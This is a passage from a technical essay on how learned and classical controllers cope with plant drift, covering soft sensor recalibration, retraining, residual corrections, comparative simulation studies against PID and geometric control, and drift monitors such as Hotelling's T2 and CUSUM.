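According to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), shifting a soft sensor's output towards the latest laboratory result is a more popular remedy than retraining. This is quick and leaves the model unchanged. In the example, the laboratory finds the plant at −0.25 while the estimate is zero. After the first correction of 0.25, the plant settles at about −0.04, and repeated corrections bring it to zero.

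But a constant correction is right only for the conditions the samples came from. If the steady load later disappears, the corrected soft sensor leaves the plant at +0.25, whereas the uncorrected one would have held it at zero. This happens because the correction treats a fault in the command's effect as a fixed offset.

Recalibration can also make a policy perform worse if the policy learned to compensate for the old error, as in the earlier example of a technician repairing an offset sensor.

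### Retraining on recent data

Retraining can correct more than an offset. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) describes two common schedules. Engineers can retrain daily or weekly when a process drifts slowly, or they can wait for a trigger, such as errors that stay above a threshold for several periods in a row.

Retraining is sometimes too slow. *BALLAST* (2026), a simulation study of a safety check that relies on a plant model, treats pump wear as a normal operating condition. It finds that the model needs retraining once the actuator parameters have drifted by about 15%, and estimates that fine-tuning on recent logs would take 2 to 4 days. That is fast enough for a wearing pump but far too slow for a new batch of ore.

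Choosing the data for updates is also a problem, because old records describe the plant as it was before it changed, but they may be the only records of rare conditions. Wang and Chiang's updates use the most recent 3,000 hours of data, or about four months. A network trained only on a window of that length would have no winter data by September. If it lost what it had learned about how the plant behaves in the cold, tests on recent data would not show the loss.

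Hotvedt and colleagues avoided this in their two-weekly and six-monthly updates by training on all the data collected so far. But training on everything takes longer as the records grow, and very old data may add little. A compromise is to keep a permanent set of rare cases and include it in every round of training and testing. Engineers still have to decide which of those cases match the plant as it wears.

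Recent data also comes from a plant that the controller was running, so it can be as ambiguous as the example plant's earlier log. Once $b$ has fallen to 0.5, the true model ($a = 1.2$, $b = 0.5$) and a model of a more unstable plant with a healthy actuator ($a = 1.65$, $b = 1$) fit a new log equally well. Restoring the original factor of 0.3 requires a gain of 1.8 under the first model and 1.35 under the second. On the real plant, a gain of 1.35 gives a factor of 0.525, so retraining on the wrong model would recover only about half of the lost performance.

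This problem is worse for the soft sensor because, unless someone adds laboratory results, the log contains only the sensor's own estimates, which stayed at the target value throughout. Retraining on those estimates would preserve the error.

### Continuous adaptation

A model can also learn from each new measurement as it arrives. In experiments by Hotvedt and colleagues, the model started from its current parameters and took a few small steps towards values that fit the latest reading. This method gave the lowest errors when readings were frequent, but it has its own risks.

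Neural networks that learn this way are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting to new data erodes what they learned from old data. Larger update steps let the model follow the plant faster but also make it forget faster. The best step size can change over time, and there may be no time to search for it again while the plant is running.

An adapting model can also learn from a faulty sensor. If a thermometer slowly starts reading high, the model may adjust as if the plant itself had changed. Its prediction errors then stay small, which removes one sign of the fault. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, a review of learned models for filtration plants, warns about this problem and adds that continuous retraining can gradually move a model outside the operating envelope in which engineers validated it.

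*Unsupervised Multi-Sensor Condition Monitoring of AODD Pump Systems* recommends that engineers keep the original monitoring model as a reference and collect new baseline data only after staff have confirmed that the pump is healthy. Otherwise, data from a worn pump could become the baseline for normal operation.

If the adapting model is part of the controller, it also affects the data it learns from next. For example, in simulations by Rohrs and colleagues, the gain of a classical adaptive controller drifted until the loop became unstable.

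After thousands of small updates, the model in operation is also no longer the one that engineers tested, so old test results reveal little about how it will behave. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems* calls for version control, stated criteria for retraining and a way to roll back. Rolling back restores a tested model, but that model may no longer match the plant, which has worn since the test.

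### Small corrections to a frozen model

One way to keep the validated version is to freeze it and learn only a limited correction. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) do this for soft sensors in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, partly because changing a model's parameters can invalidate its certification. At the start of each operating period, they use a language model to classify the likely problem from shift logs and maintenance records as an offset, a change of scale, a hidden load, a different response speed or a changed relation to the output.

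The system combines this judgment with process signals and any available laboratory results, then applies a bounded correction. If the evidence is weak or contradictory, it falls back to the original model. In tests on mineral thickening and penicillin fermentation data, it reduced the average error by over 20% in the major types of shift. However, it depends on usable records and assumes that the main operating condition doesn't change often within a period.

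Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, apply the idea to a policy. They trained simulated robots to run without faults, froze the policies, and then introduced faults such as weaker actuators or stiffer joints. A small second controller adds its own command to that of the frozen policy:

$$\text{command} = \text{frozen policy} + \text{correction}$$

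The correction learns from the difference between the robot's actual joint movements and a recording of the same policy running without faults. One part of it adapts quickly to passing disturbances, and a slower part accumulates lasting corrections. A supervisor gives the correction more influence when the average reward stays below its best past value, and lets that influence decay otherwise. The table gives average scores over 30 runs with moderate faults:

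| Robot and fault | Frozen policy | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, weaker actuators | 3,612 | 7,239 |
| Half-cheetah, more joint damping | 5,093 | 7,502 |
| Half-cheetah, more ground friction | 11,958 | 19,517 |
| Humanoid, weaker actuators | 8,168 | 13,981 |
| Humanoid, more joint damping | 10,108 | 15,282 |
| Humanoid, more ground friction | 11,099 | 19,825 |

These averages correspond to gains of 47% to 100% for the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, and 51% to 79% for the humanoid. These gains don't match the abstract's figures of "up to" 66% and 53%. The humanoid's scores also varied widely between runs.

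Another method, which estimated the fault and passed the estimate to its policy, scored slightly higher on the half-cheetah with weaker actuators, at 7,548. But it needed training on such faults in advance, and on the humanoid it scored below the frozen policy.

The correction made things worse under some of the most severe faults, when the humanoid or a four-legged robot lost its coordination. Jayasinghe and colleagues put a hard bound on the correction but do not formally prove that the loop stays stable, and a bounded command can still destabilise a plant if it comes at the wrong moment.

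The bound also limits what the correction can repair. Jayasinghe and colleagues clip each part of the correction at 0.15. With the same clip, a correction for the half-strength actuator in the example plant could restore the original response only within about 0.17 of the setpoint, so it would help with everyday disturbances but do little in an emergency.

Their method also blocks corrections that oppose the frozen policy's overall command. In a plant with one actuator, it could therefore compensate if the actuator became too weak, but not if it became too strong. The method also needs a trustworthy reward during operation. If the reward came from the drifting soft sensor in the earlier example, it would not reveal the problem, and the supervisor would not act.

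When a fault persists, engineers can transfer the slow part of the correction to a fixed add-on. This frees the online part to handle new faults, but it creates a new version of the controller that someone has to validate.

### Conventional loops drift too

Deterministic controllers also need upkeep, and many don't get it. Around 2000, Desborough and Miller reported on 26,000 PID controllers in the process industries. They rated 16% as excellent, 16% as acceptable, 22% as fair and 10% as poor. The other 36% were effectively open-loop, because an operator had switched them to manual or their output was stuck at a limit much of the time. This was normal for some of them, such as controllers that a plant uses only during startup.

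Nash (2020) analysed data from 116 plants and found that 14% of loops spent most of their time outside their intended mode and 20% needed retuning, compared with over 30% and 65% in a widely cited 1993 article. But Nash runs a company that sells loop-monitoring software, and the data came from its customers, who probably pay more attention to their loops than most plants do. *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line* (Rice, 2026), which draws on nearly 200 plants for the same company, reports that loops that staff considered healthy were often saturated, in the wrong mode or missing their targets, but gives no percentages.

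PID loops can deteriorate about as quickly as some of the soft sensors. According to *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016), half the PID loops in a typical plant perform worse after six months. In a 2019 survey by Control Station, the same monitoring company, only 27% of practitioners said they tuned their loops at least once a year.

Part of the reason is a shortage of people. Desborough and Miller estimated that a typical control engineer was responsible for 200 to 400 controllers. They also found that tuning solved only a small proportion of the problems, because many came from valves, sensors or other parts of the process.

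A PID loop is still easier to repair once someone notices the problem. An engineer can write down the three gains, change them, test the response, and restore the old values if the new ones are worse. Retraining a network requires suitable data, a check that the network still handles rare conditions, and a new round of validation. Plants that struggle to keep three gains up to date will find retraining even harder, unless they automate much of it.

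## Tests of learned and classical controllers under the same changes

Neither learned nor classical controllers stay well tuned for long, so counting the failures of one kind doesn't show which copes better when conditions change. The direct test is to run both on the same plant and change something. Several groups have published such tests since 2025, nearly all in simulation. The learned controller performs better in some and worse in others, and the result often depends on how carefully the researchers prepared the classical one.

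### Conditions for a fair comparison

It is easy to make a comparison unfair by accident, by designing only one of the controllers for the changed conditions. Suppose an engineer adds two steps of delay to the example plant and trains a policy on it until the policy holds the state near the setpoint. The law $u = -0.9x$ goes unstable with this delay, as in the earlier example. The policy does better because its designer knew about the delay. If the engineer uses the same knowledge to lower the law's gain from 0.9 to 0.35, the law also stabilises the delayed plant, and the swings shrink by about 13% per step. However, the lower gain corrects errors more slowly when there is no delay, shrinking an error to only 0.85 of its size per step, instead of 0.3.

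Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, found similar imbalances in research on quadrotors, small drones with four rotors. Researchers had largely accepted that reinforcement learning follows a fast trajectory better than geometric control, a standard classical method. A geometric controller has two loops. The first calculates the acceleration that would bring the drone to its target position, and the second tilts the drone so that its thrust produces that acceleration.

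For a fair test, both controllers need the same objective. Reinforcement learning tunes a policy against a numerical score over millions of simulated steps, while engineers often adjust a classical controller by hand until it seems good enough. Both controllers also need data from the same task. Researchers often tuned the classical controller on a hovering drone, where a crash is less likely, and then tested it on fast curves. Both also need the same information about the trajectory ahead. The full geometric control law includes feedforward terms, which use the target's upcoming acceleration and rotation so the drone can start turning in time. Several studies left out some or all of these terms, and one of those studies still gave its learned policy the upcoming waypoints.

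Kunapuli and colleagues removed all three differences. An automatic search chose the eight gains of the geometric controller, using the same score and the same curves that trained the policy. Both controllers received the next ten waypoints. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated flights along random looping curves, each starting from a disturbed position:

| Drone | Score, learned (maximum 15) | Score, geometric | Position error, learned | Position error, geometric |
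|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quadrotor | 14.20 | 13.45 | 0.119 m | 0.158 m |
| Quadrotor with a rigid arm | 13.62 | 13.79 | 0.118 m | 0.136 m |

The remaining gap is small, and on the drone with an arm the geometric controller scored slightly higher. The policy corrected the initial disturbance faster but kept a small constant offset, while the geometric controller took longer but brought its error to zero.

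The feedforward terms mattered most. On the drone with an arm, the geometric controller's position error rose from 0.136 m to 0.153 m with gains tuned for hovering, to 0.167 m with gains tuned by hand, and to 0.318 m without feedforward. The policy's error more than tripled without the same information. Kunapuli and colleagues did not repeat the earlier experiments, so their results don't show exactly how much of each published gap came from unequal treatment.

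The policy's faster response still helps in some tasks. In a test where the drone had to catch thrown balls, the policy caught 65% and the geometric controller caught 30% when the drone had 0.79 seconds to reach the ball. With 1.09 seconds, the policy caught 100% and the geometric controller caught 37%. With almost 2 seconds, both caught nearly all the balls.

### Changes in the vehicle

Kunapuli and colleagues then varied the drone's mass, inertia and thrust within a 20% range. The policy and the geometric controller, both optimised on the unchanged drone, lost little accuracy, and their position errors each grew by about 0.005 m. The policy's score fell by 0.9 and the geometric controller's by 1.4.

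Domain randomisation helped only the policy. When the researchers optimised both controllers over a 40% range and tested them on the 20% range, the policy's error fell from 0.124 m to 0.113 m, while the geometric controller's rose from 0.163 m to 0.216 m. The geometric controller had only eight gains to adjust, too few to compensate for a wrong model of the drone.

The second change was to simulate realistic motors, which need time to change speed and have a maximum thrust. The policy trained without realistic motors failed badly, with a position error of 0.856 m and a score of 2.9 out of 15. The geometric controller, also tuned without them, had an error of 0.234 m. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned to jump between extreme commands, which the simple simulator carried out instantly but the realistic motors could not. After training with realistic motors, the policy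 was slightly more accurate than the retuned geometric controller, with an error of 0.164 m against 0.183 m.

Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, found the same kind of split. In their simulation, a small spacecraft descends from 93 km to 10 km and slows from 7,378 m/s to about 150 m/s. Two tail flaps and thrusters must keep it at the correct angles to the oncoming air. The angle of attack matters most because it affects how quickly the craft slows and how much force and heat it must withstand.

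The classical controller was a gain-scheduled PID, whose gains vary with the craft's speed and the pressure of the oncoming air. It also included a feedforward model of the craft. The learned controller used reinforcement learning with the craft's nominal (standard) mass, flap speed and starting attitude, though the flight path varied. The researchers then made changes that had not occurred in training:

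| Test condition | Learned controller compared with PID |
|---|---|
| Nominal conditions | Better overall, with fewer large errors in angle of attack |
| Rotated inertia, as if the load sat askew | Less robust |
| Starting angles up to 10° off | Much less reliable |
| Slower flaps | More robust, while the PID's performance collapsed below 14 rad/s |

The flap speed, which measures how quickly a flap can follow changing commands, was nominally 30 rad/s. In nominal conditions, the PID's error was more often very close to zero, much like the geometric controller's on the drone.

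The policy failed at new starting angles because every training flight began at the same attitude, which gave it little experience of correcting a different one. A PID controller responds to the size of an error regardless of where the flight began. Fabisch and colleagues found that they could not rely on the policy even slightly away from the nominal attitude without testing each case.

They suspect that the policy coped with slow flaps because reinforcement learning adds random variations to its commands during training. If so, the benefit is accidental, and they caution that it is not guaranteed to cover any particular range of flap speeds.

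### Training for the changes

Fabisch and colleagues next trained with varied conditions. They tested on 100 randomly drawn combinations, with the mass up to 20% off, the principal moments of inertia up to 10% off, the inertia axes rotated by up to 10°, and flap speeds from 12 to 30 rad/s. They also tested a hybrid that added the policy's command to the PID's. The ranges in the table cover three training runs:

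| Controller | Completed descents | Median error in angle of attack | Error exceeded 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 79% | 0.05° | 2.96° |
| Hybrid | 93–94% | 0.05–0.07° | 0.59–0.83° |
| Policy alone | 98–100% | 0.10–0.12° | 0.80–0.86° |

Most of the time, the PID was about twice as accurate as the policy alone, but its worst errors were larger and it lost control more often. The policy alone was worse at keeping the nose pointed along the flight path, with a 98th-percentile error of 1.8° to 2.0°, compared with 0.6° for the PID. Both learned designs also used the thrusters and flaps more than the PID did.

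The PID was at a disadvantage in this test because its designers chose the gains for 21 linear models along the nominal flight path, and the study reports no retuning for the wider range. The loop becomes unstable at flap speeds below 14 rad/s. If the test speeds were spread evenly between 12 and 30 rad/s, about 11 of the 100 would have been below 14, which would explain roughly half of the PID's 21 failures. Large rotations of the inertia were another frequent cause.

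The researchers also selected the best saved version of each learned controller by its worst result over 30 sample conditions, but made no such selection for the PID. However, they report that some training used only flap speeds from 25 to 30 rad/s. If this applies to the best policies, they also handled flaps moving at less than half the slowest speed in their training.

The results therefore show that policies trained for a range of conditions can outperform a PID designed for the centre of that range. They don't show how well a PID would do if an automatic search chose its gains for the same range, but running such a search on the spacecraft simulator would. In the example plant, a lower gain was enough to deal with the delay and might also help with slow flaps. But retuning the geometric drone controller over a wide range made it worse.

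### Hybrids that limit the policy

A hybrid keeps the classical controller running and lets a policy modify its behavior. In an additive, or residual, hybrid, the policy's command is added to the classical controller's, as in the corrections to frozen policies described earlier. The safety of this approach depends on the size of the correction. In the spacecraft, the policy's correction had the same limits as its commands when it flew alone, so a bad correction could override the PID.

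Fabisch and colleagues also built a gain-scheduling hybrid, in which the policy issues no commands. It multiplies each of twelve gains in the PID controller by

$$f = 10^{x/20}, \qquad -6 \le x \le 6$$

where $x$ is the policy's output. An output of zero leaves the gain unchanged, and the limits are about half and double its original value.

In the example plant, such a policy could move the gain of 0.9 anywhere between 0.45 and 1.8. Near the setpoint, the state would then shrink to at most 0.75 of its size at each step, even if the policy chose the worst permitted gain every time. With two steps of delay, the policy could also help by halving the gain to 0.45, which would stabilise the loop that goes unstable at 0.9.

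However, the limits are safe only for some plants. If the actuator weakens to $b = 0.4$, the original law still works, with a factor of 0.84, but a policy that wrongly halved the gain would raise the factor to 1.02 and make the state grow.

In the spacecraft tests, the limits made the hybrid behave more like the PID. When the starting attitude changed, a gain-scheduling hybrid trained only on nominal conditions was almost as reliable as the PID. The additive hybrid usually lost less performance than the policy alone. With slow flaps, both hybrids typically performed close to the PID's level, so they lost most of the policy's advantage. The gain-scheduling version also trained more consistently, but its best performance was lower. Fabisch and colleagues left it out of the final comparison over 100 conditions.

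The researchers consider the additive hybrid the most promising design, although the policy alone completed more descents. An operator can switch off the hybrid's learned part and still have a working PID controller.

Engineers can limit a learned policy's role further by using it only during design. Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated process with three inputs. The controller had to bring the output to a target while limiting energy use and wear. The best learned policy kept two inputs fixed and used the third to reach the target. The researchers copied the two fixed values, retuned a PID controller for the third input, and removed the policy.

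This hybrid scored −203.46, compared with −204.92 for the best learned policy and −291.56 for a PID with neutral values for the other two inputs (values closer to zero are better). Training was unreliable. With two of the three learning methods, including the best one, the 50 runs split into clear successes and clear failures, so it was useful to be able to discard the policy after one good run.

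But the plain PID was a weak baseline. Both fixed values were at the limits of their permitted ranges, so trying the four combinations of limits would have found them without learning. The researchers, who work for a company that sells AI for manufacturing, did not test what happens when the process changes.

### Changes in the surroundings

In *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025) kept the vehicle the same and changed its surroundings. They simulated drones flying between random points in caves. They trained or tuned every controller in one space, then tested it both there and in an unfamiliar one. One pair of spaces consisted of two simple rooms, one with a large block and one with pillars. The other pair used scans of real tunnels and a large chamber.

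The classical controller planned a path through the whole map and then followed it. The learned one simulated 1,024 possible command sequences over a short horizon at each step and combined them, giving more weight to those with lower costs. A network that had learned from earlier flights proposed the sequences. For comparison, the researchers included the same short-range planner without the network, which drew its sequences from a simple random distribution. The table gives the share of 100 flights that reached their goal:

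| Controller | Block to pillars | Tunnels to chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, plans the whole path | 100% to 94% | 93% to 86% |
| Short-range planner without learning | 98% to 93% | 90% to 78% |
| Short-range planner with learning | 100% to 71% | 88% to 76% |

These figures come from the study's results table. The accompanying text swaps the 93% and the 88%.

In the pillars, the learned planner lost 29 percentage points and the unlearned one lost 5, so the learned proposals probably caused most of the drop. In the chamber, both lost 12 points. The chamber may have been harder for any controller that looks only a short way ahead, in which case the learned planner's drop there is not evidence against learning. The classical controller did better partly because it had access to the whole route. Each result comes from 100 flights, so differences of a few points could be chance.

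The classical controller was also much slower. In the tunnels, its successful flights averaged 145 seconds, compared with 43 for the learned planner. Ward and colleagues therefore built a combined controller that switched between the two.

The largest reported fall in performance comes from a study with no classical controller. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a policy that performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180° and drives away forwards. The policy consists of a fixed command for each of five phases and the conditions for moving from one phase to the next. A system of language models had refined it on dry asphalt from a single starting state, where its reported success rate was 90.11%.

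Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran 1,152 simulated trials. They accepted a trial if the car turned to within 10° of 180° and had stopped spinning and sliding when the policy handed back control. Only 16.9% passed. Most of the others failed to complete the turn or turned too far.

The drop from 90% to 17% cannot be attributed entirely to changed conditions. The trials varied the weather and the time the car had to settle before starting, but they also varied two of the policy's own settings: the reverse speed at which it starts to steer and the heading at which it starts to counter-steer. Changing these settings is like testing a PID controller with the wrong gains, and six of their twelve combinations never passed.

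The best combination passed 54 of its 96 trials, or 56.2%. All 24 trials that began half a second after the simulator placed the car failed, whatever the weather. The pass rate in the other 72 trials was 75%, much closer to the original figure. The car was probably still bouncing on its suspension after half a second. Failing in that state is a real weakness in the policy, but a quarter of the trials started that way, far more often than a car on the road would be in that state.

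The headline figure overstates the effect of weather. The policy passed 20.1% of trials in clear or cloudy weather and 22.6% in rain, even though the simulated road had a third less grip in rain. It passed 4.9% in fog, but those trials also began with the car already moving, so fog may not have caused the drop.

The results also depended on the pass criterion. The combination of settings that scored highest on the simulator's own measure, at 54.2%, never passed the stricter test. With those settings, the car typically stopped turning at about 158° and reached the required heading only by coasting after the policy had finished.

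The researchers also tried two J-turns with a real car, at a low speed that was safe in simulation, and both succeeded. The measurements showed that the simulator's sideways accelerations were unrealistic. They reached about 4.9 g, which is more than any tyre can produce on asphalt. The study didn't include a classical controller in the same trials, so it can't show whether learning made the policy more fragile. A fixed schedule that an engineer had set by hand might have failed in the same places.

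### Actuator limits and anti-windup

In some tests, the learned controller performs better because the classical one lacks a standard component. In *Generalist AI Control*, Agyei and Sarhadi (2026) trained one network to control 25 different plants. It learned from 314,630 examples produced by linear-quadratic-integral (LQI) controllers, one for each plant. An LQI controller is a linear-quadratic regulator with an integral term.

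In ordinary tests, the network performed about as well as the controllers it had copied. The researchers then limited the actuator, which they had not done in training. In one test, the controllers moved a pair of masses joined by a spring, and the LQI command normally peaked at 1.36. When the researchers limited the command to 0.5, the LQI controller oscillated before settling, while the network followed the target with little overshoot. At a limit of 0.25, the LQI controller became unstable, but the network still worked. In a simulated chemical reactor, the researchers limited how fast the command could change, and only the LQI controller produced large oscillations.

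Agyei and Sarhadi attribute the oscillations in the reactor to windup, and they describe no anti-windup in the LQI controllers. They interpret the results as evidence that the network had learned robust principles of control. The network works from only the last eight readings, so it has no running sum that can keep growing while the actuator is at its limit, and this may be a simpler explanation. The example plant's original law, which has no integral term, avoided windup for the same reason.

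The network's tolerance is still useful, but anti-windup is a simple and well-known alternative. The network also needs an input that identifies the plant, can't handle plants missing from its training data, and has no stability guarantee.

An earlier comparison, Sarhadi (2025), in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, shows how much this one component can matter. The plant was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to turn by 20°. The rudder had limits on its angle and speed, and the test added noise, a disturbance and some dynamics missing from the controllers' model. The learned controller used a reinforcement-learning method called DDPG:

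| Controller | Settling time | Overshoot | Control effort | Extra delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional-derivative (PD) | Unstable | – | – | – |
| PD with anti-windup | 2.8 s | 1% | 758 | 0.19 s |
| Predictive, ignoring rudder limits | 5.0 s | 13% | 115 | 1.93 s |
| Predictive, with rudder limits | 3.8 s | 3% | 97 | 1.95 s |
| Learned (DDPG) | 5.6 s | 9% | 353 | 0.41 s |

The plain PD controller had been among the best in an easier test without these difficulties. If the harder test had included only that controller and the learned one, the learned controller would have clearly won. Adding an anti-windup gain made the PD controller the fastest and most accurate of all. This gain feeds back the difference between the requested command and the one the actuator delivers, which can help even though the controller has no integral term.

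The best controller also depends on the measure. The PD controller with anti-windup moved the rudder far more than the others and tolerated the least delay. The predictive controller that accounted for the rudder's limits was a little slower than the PD controller, but it needed about an eighth of the effort and tolerated ten times the delay. The learned controller was acceptable on most measures without using a model of the vehicle, but Sarhadi needed several days to tune it.

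### The tests side by side

| Study | Change | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunapuli and colleagues | Drone's mass, inertia and thrust; realistic motors | Learned controller lost less of its score when mass, inertia and thrust varied; it failed with realistic motors unless trained with them | Simulation only |
| Fabisch and colleagues | Spacecraft's starting attitude, inertia and flap speed | After nominal training, learned controller lost on attitude and inertia but won on slow flaps; after varied training, it completed 98–100% of descents against 79% for PID | No reported retuning of the PID for the wider range |
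| Ward and colleagues | Unfamiliar caves | Learned controller fell from 100% to 71% and from 88% to 76%; classical fell from 100% to 94% and from 93% to 86% | Only the classical controller planned the whole path |
| Chandra Shekar and colleagues | Weather, starting state and the policy's own settings | 90.11% success originally, 16.9% in the new trials | No classical controller, and an unrealistic simulation of forces |
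| Agyei and Sarhadi | Limits on the actuator's range and speed | Learned controller stayed stable where LQI oscillated or diverged | No anti-windup described for the LQI controllers |
| Sarhadi | Rudder limits, noise, a disturbance and missing dynamics | PD with anti-windup was most accurate, plain PD was unstable, and the learned controller was acceptable | One simulated vehicle and one learning method |

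## Detecting drift and unfamiliar conditions during operation

Unlike the researchers in the tests above, operators of a real plant can't choose which changes occur, so they need to notice them in time. A monitor calculates a score from the running system and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. What a monitor can detect depends on what it measures, which may be the controller's inputs, the learned model's uncertainty, the gap between the plant and its model, the activity inside a network, or the outcome of control.

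### Inputs

The simple range check described earlier works for the fading copy of the control law, which has only one input. With several sensors, separate range checks miss unusual combinations. Suppose two thermometers in the same tank normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be their readings, in standard deviations from the average. A distance score called Hotelling's $T^2$ takes the correlation into account:

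$$T^2 = \frac{y_1^2 - 2\rho\,y_1 y_2 + y_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

$T^2$ is 4.2 if both thermometers read 2 too high, but 80 if one reads 2 too high and the other 2 too low. Only the mismatched pair exceeds a limit of 11.8, although neither reading is unusual alone. With that limit, independent normal samples cause a false alarm about once in 370 samples.

Raw camera images contain too many numbers for this formula, so engineers usually apply a distance or density score to a compressed version of the image that a network produces. The score misses anything the compression discards.

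A distance score is calculated for one sample at a time. A two-sample test compares a batch of recent inputs with a batch from the training data, so it can detect changes too small to see in any single reading. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of readings at or below each value in the two batches and measures the largest difference.

Suppose the actuator strength $b$ of the example plant falls from 1 to 0.75, and random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 push the plant at each step. The state then varies slightly more than before, producing a gap of about 0.028. Even with independent readings and a very long training record, the test needs about 3,500 recent readings before a gap that small passes its 1% threshold. A test of the spread alone needs about 170, but it would miss a change in the average.

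### The model's own uncertainty

Engineers can also use disagreement among an ensemble of networks as the score. The straight, flat and fading copies agree for states between −1 and 1 but disagree at 2, which shows that 2 is an unfamiliar state. But if all three copies faded in the same way, they would give no warning, like the overconfident ensembles in Rocha and colleagues' tests.

Near the setpoint, disagreement among the three copies also can't reveal a weaker actuator. None of them takes $b$ as an input, so they all keep issuing the same command as $b$ falls.

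Another method trains a second network to reproduce the first network's output on the training data, and uses the difference between their outputs as the score. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared this method with ensembles on two simple simulated vehicles. They added a function that training could not change, to keep both scores informative far from the training data. In their main set-up, the second network did at least as well as the ensemble and used less computation.

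### Residuals and the cumulative-sum test

A residual is the difference between a measurement and a model's prediction. For the example plant with a known steady load $d$, it is

$$r_{k+1} = x_{k+1} - (1.2\,x_k + u_k + d)$$

If the integral controller is holding the plant at zero against a load of 0.3 and $b$ has fallen to 0.75, the command settles at −0.4. The model predicts that the actuator will contribute −0.4, but it contributes only −0.3, so the residual averages 0.1, a shift of one standard deviation of the disturbances. The measured state still averages zero because feedback compensates for the wear.

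A single residual of 0.1 means nothing, because the disturbances produce larger ones all the time. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations in the same direction. With $r$ in standard deviations, it calculates

$$S_{\text{next}} = \max(0,\; S + r - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ pulls the sum back towards zero in normal operation. Engineers usually set it to half the shift they want to find. A second sum, with the sign of $r$ reversed, watches for downward shifts.

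The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. After the average rose by about 1.3 standard deviations, the next five readings were 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43. The sum rose from 0.14 to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, passing $h$ and triggering the alarm on the fifth reading. None of the five readings would have crossed a plain limit at three standard deviations.

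The chapter also gives the average number of samples before an alarm, for the two-sided CUSUM and the plain limit:

| Shift in the average, in standard deviations | CUSUM | Plain limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the plain limit and detects small shifts much sooner. The plain limit detects large shifts slightly sooner, so engineers often run both.

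Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, explain that the CUSUM chart has the shortest worst-case detection delay of any test with as few false alarms, provided that the samples are independent and engineers know their distributions before and after the change.

A residual measures the difference between the plant's behavior and the model's prediction, but it doesn't identify the cause. If the load rises by 0.1 while the actuator works normally, the average residual is also 0.1. An engineer can distinguish a load change from an actuator fault by adding a small probe signal to the command, as in the earlier identification experiments.

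Without a steady load, the average residual stays at zero however weak the actuator is, because the average command is zero. The monitor can then track the product of the residual and the command. When $b$ falls to 0.5 under the engineer's law, the average of this product moves away from zero by about one standard deviation, as measured under normal conditions. The product isn't Gaussian, so engineers would have to find a suitable threshold by simulation.

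### False alarms at control speed

Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm about once every 465 samples. In a factory that inspects one part an hour, that is one false alarm every 19 days, which is tolerable. On a controller that takes ten samples a second, the same settings would produce one every 47 seconds, or about 1,860 a day.

A higher threshold makes false alarms much rarer and adds little delay. As Polunchenko and Raghavan describe, when false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between them. By a standard approximation, raising $h$ from 5 to 16 extends that time from 47 seconds to about a month, while the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows from 1.0 to 3.2 seconds. The added delay is negligible for an actuator that wears over months.

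The calculation assumes independent, normally distributed residuals that average exactly zero. Real models have small permanent errors, and a sum that runs for weeks is sensitive to them. A permanent error of a tenth of a standard deviation reduces the one-month figure to about three days.

Learned classifiers can also raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a network labels each moment as normal or abnormal and mislabels 1% of normal moments. At ten checks a second, it raises about 8,640 false alarms a day. If a real emergency occurs once a month and lasts ten seconds, a network that catches every moment of it raises 100 true alarms a month and about 259,000 false ones. Reducing the false alarms to one a day would require an error rate of about 1 in 864,000 on normal moments.

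Engineers can require several abnormal labels in a row. If the errors were independent, three in a row would happen less than once a day. But two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, so a network that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next.

### Correlated samples

The run lengths in the table also assume independent samples. In *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*, Chin and Apley (2008) explain that faster measurement tends to make successive samples correlated. Control limits designed for independent data are then usually too narrow, which causes extra false alarms.

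In the example plant, the correlation between successive states is 0.3 under the engineer's law, but 0.75 if the actuator is working at half strength. Random deviations then tend to persist in one direction for several steps, and a CUSUM adds them up. Over a long period, a sum of samples with a correlation of 0.75 wanders about 2.6 times as far as a sum of independent samples with the same spread.

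A common way to estimate the spread uses the differences between successive readings. These are small when the readings are correlated, so the method underestimates the spread. With a correlation of 0.75, it gives half the true standard deviation. A limit meant to be at three standard deviations is then at 1.5, and false alarms occur about every seven or eight samples instead of every 370.

Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart*, found the same effect for $T^2$ when they estimated the spread from successive differences. When they used the ordinary estimate instead, correlation made false alarms rarer than intended. The limit was therefore higher than necessary, which they expected to delay the detection of real shifts.

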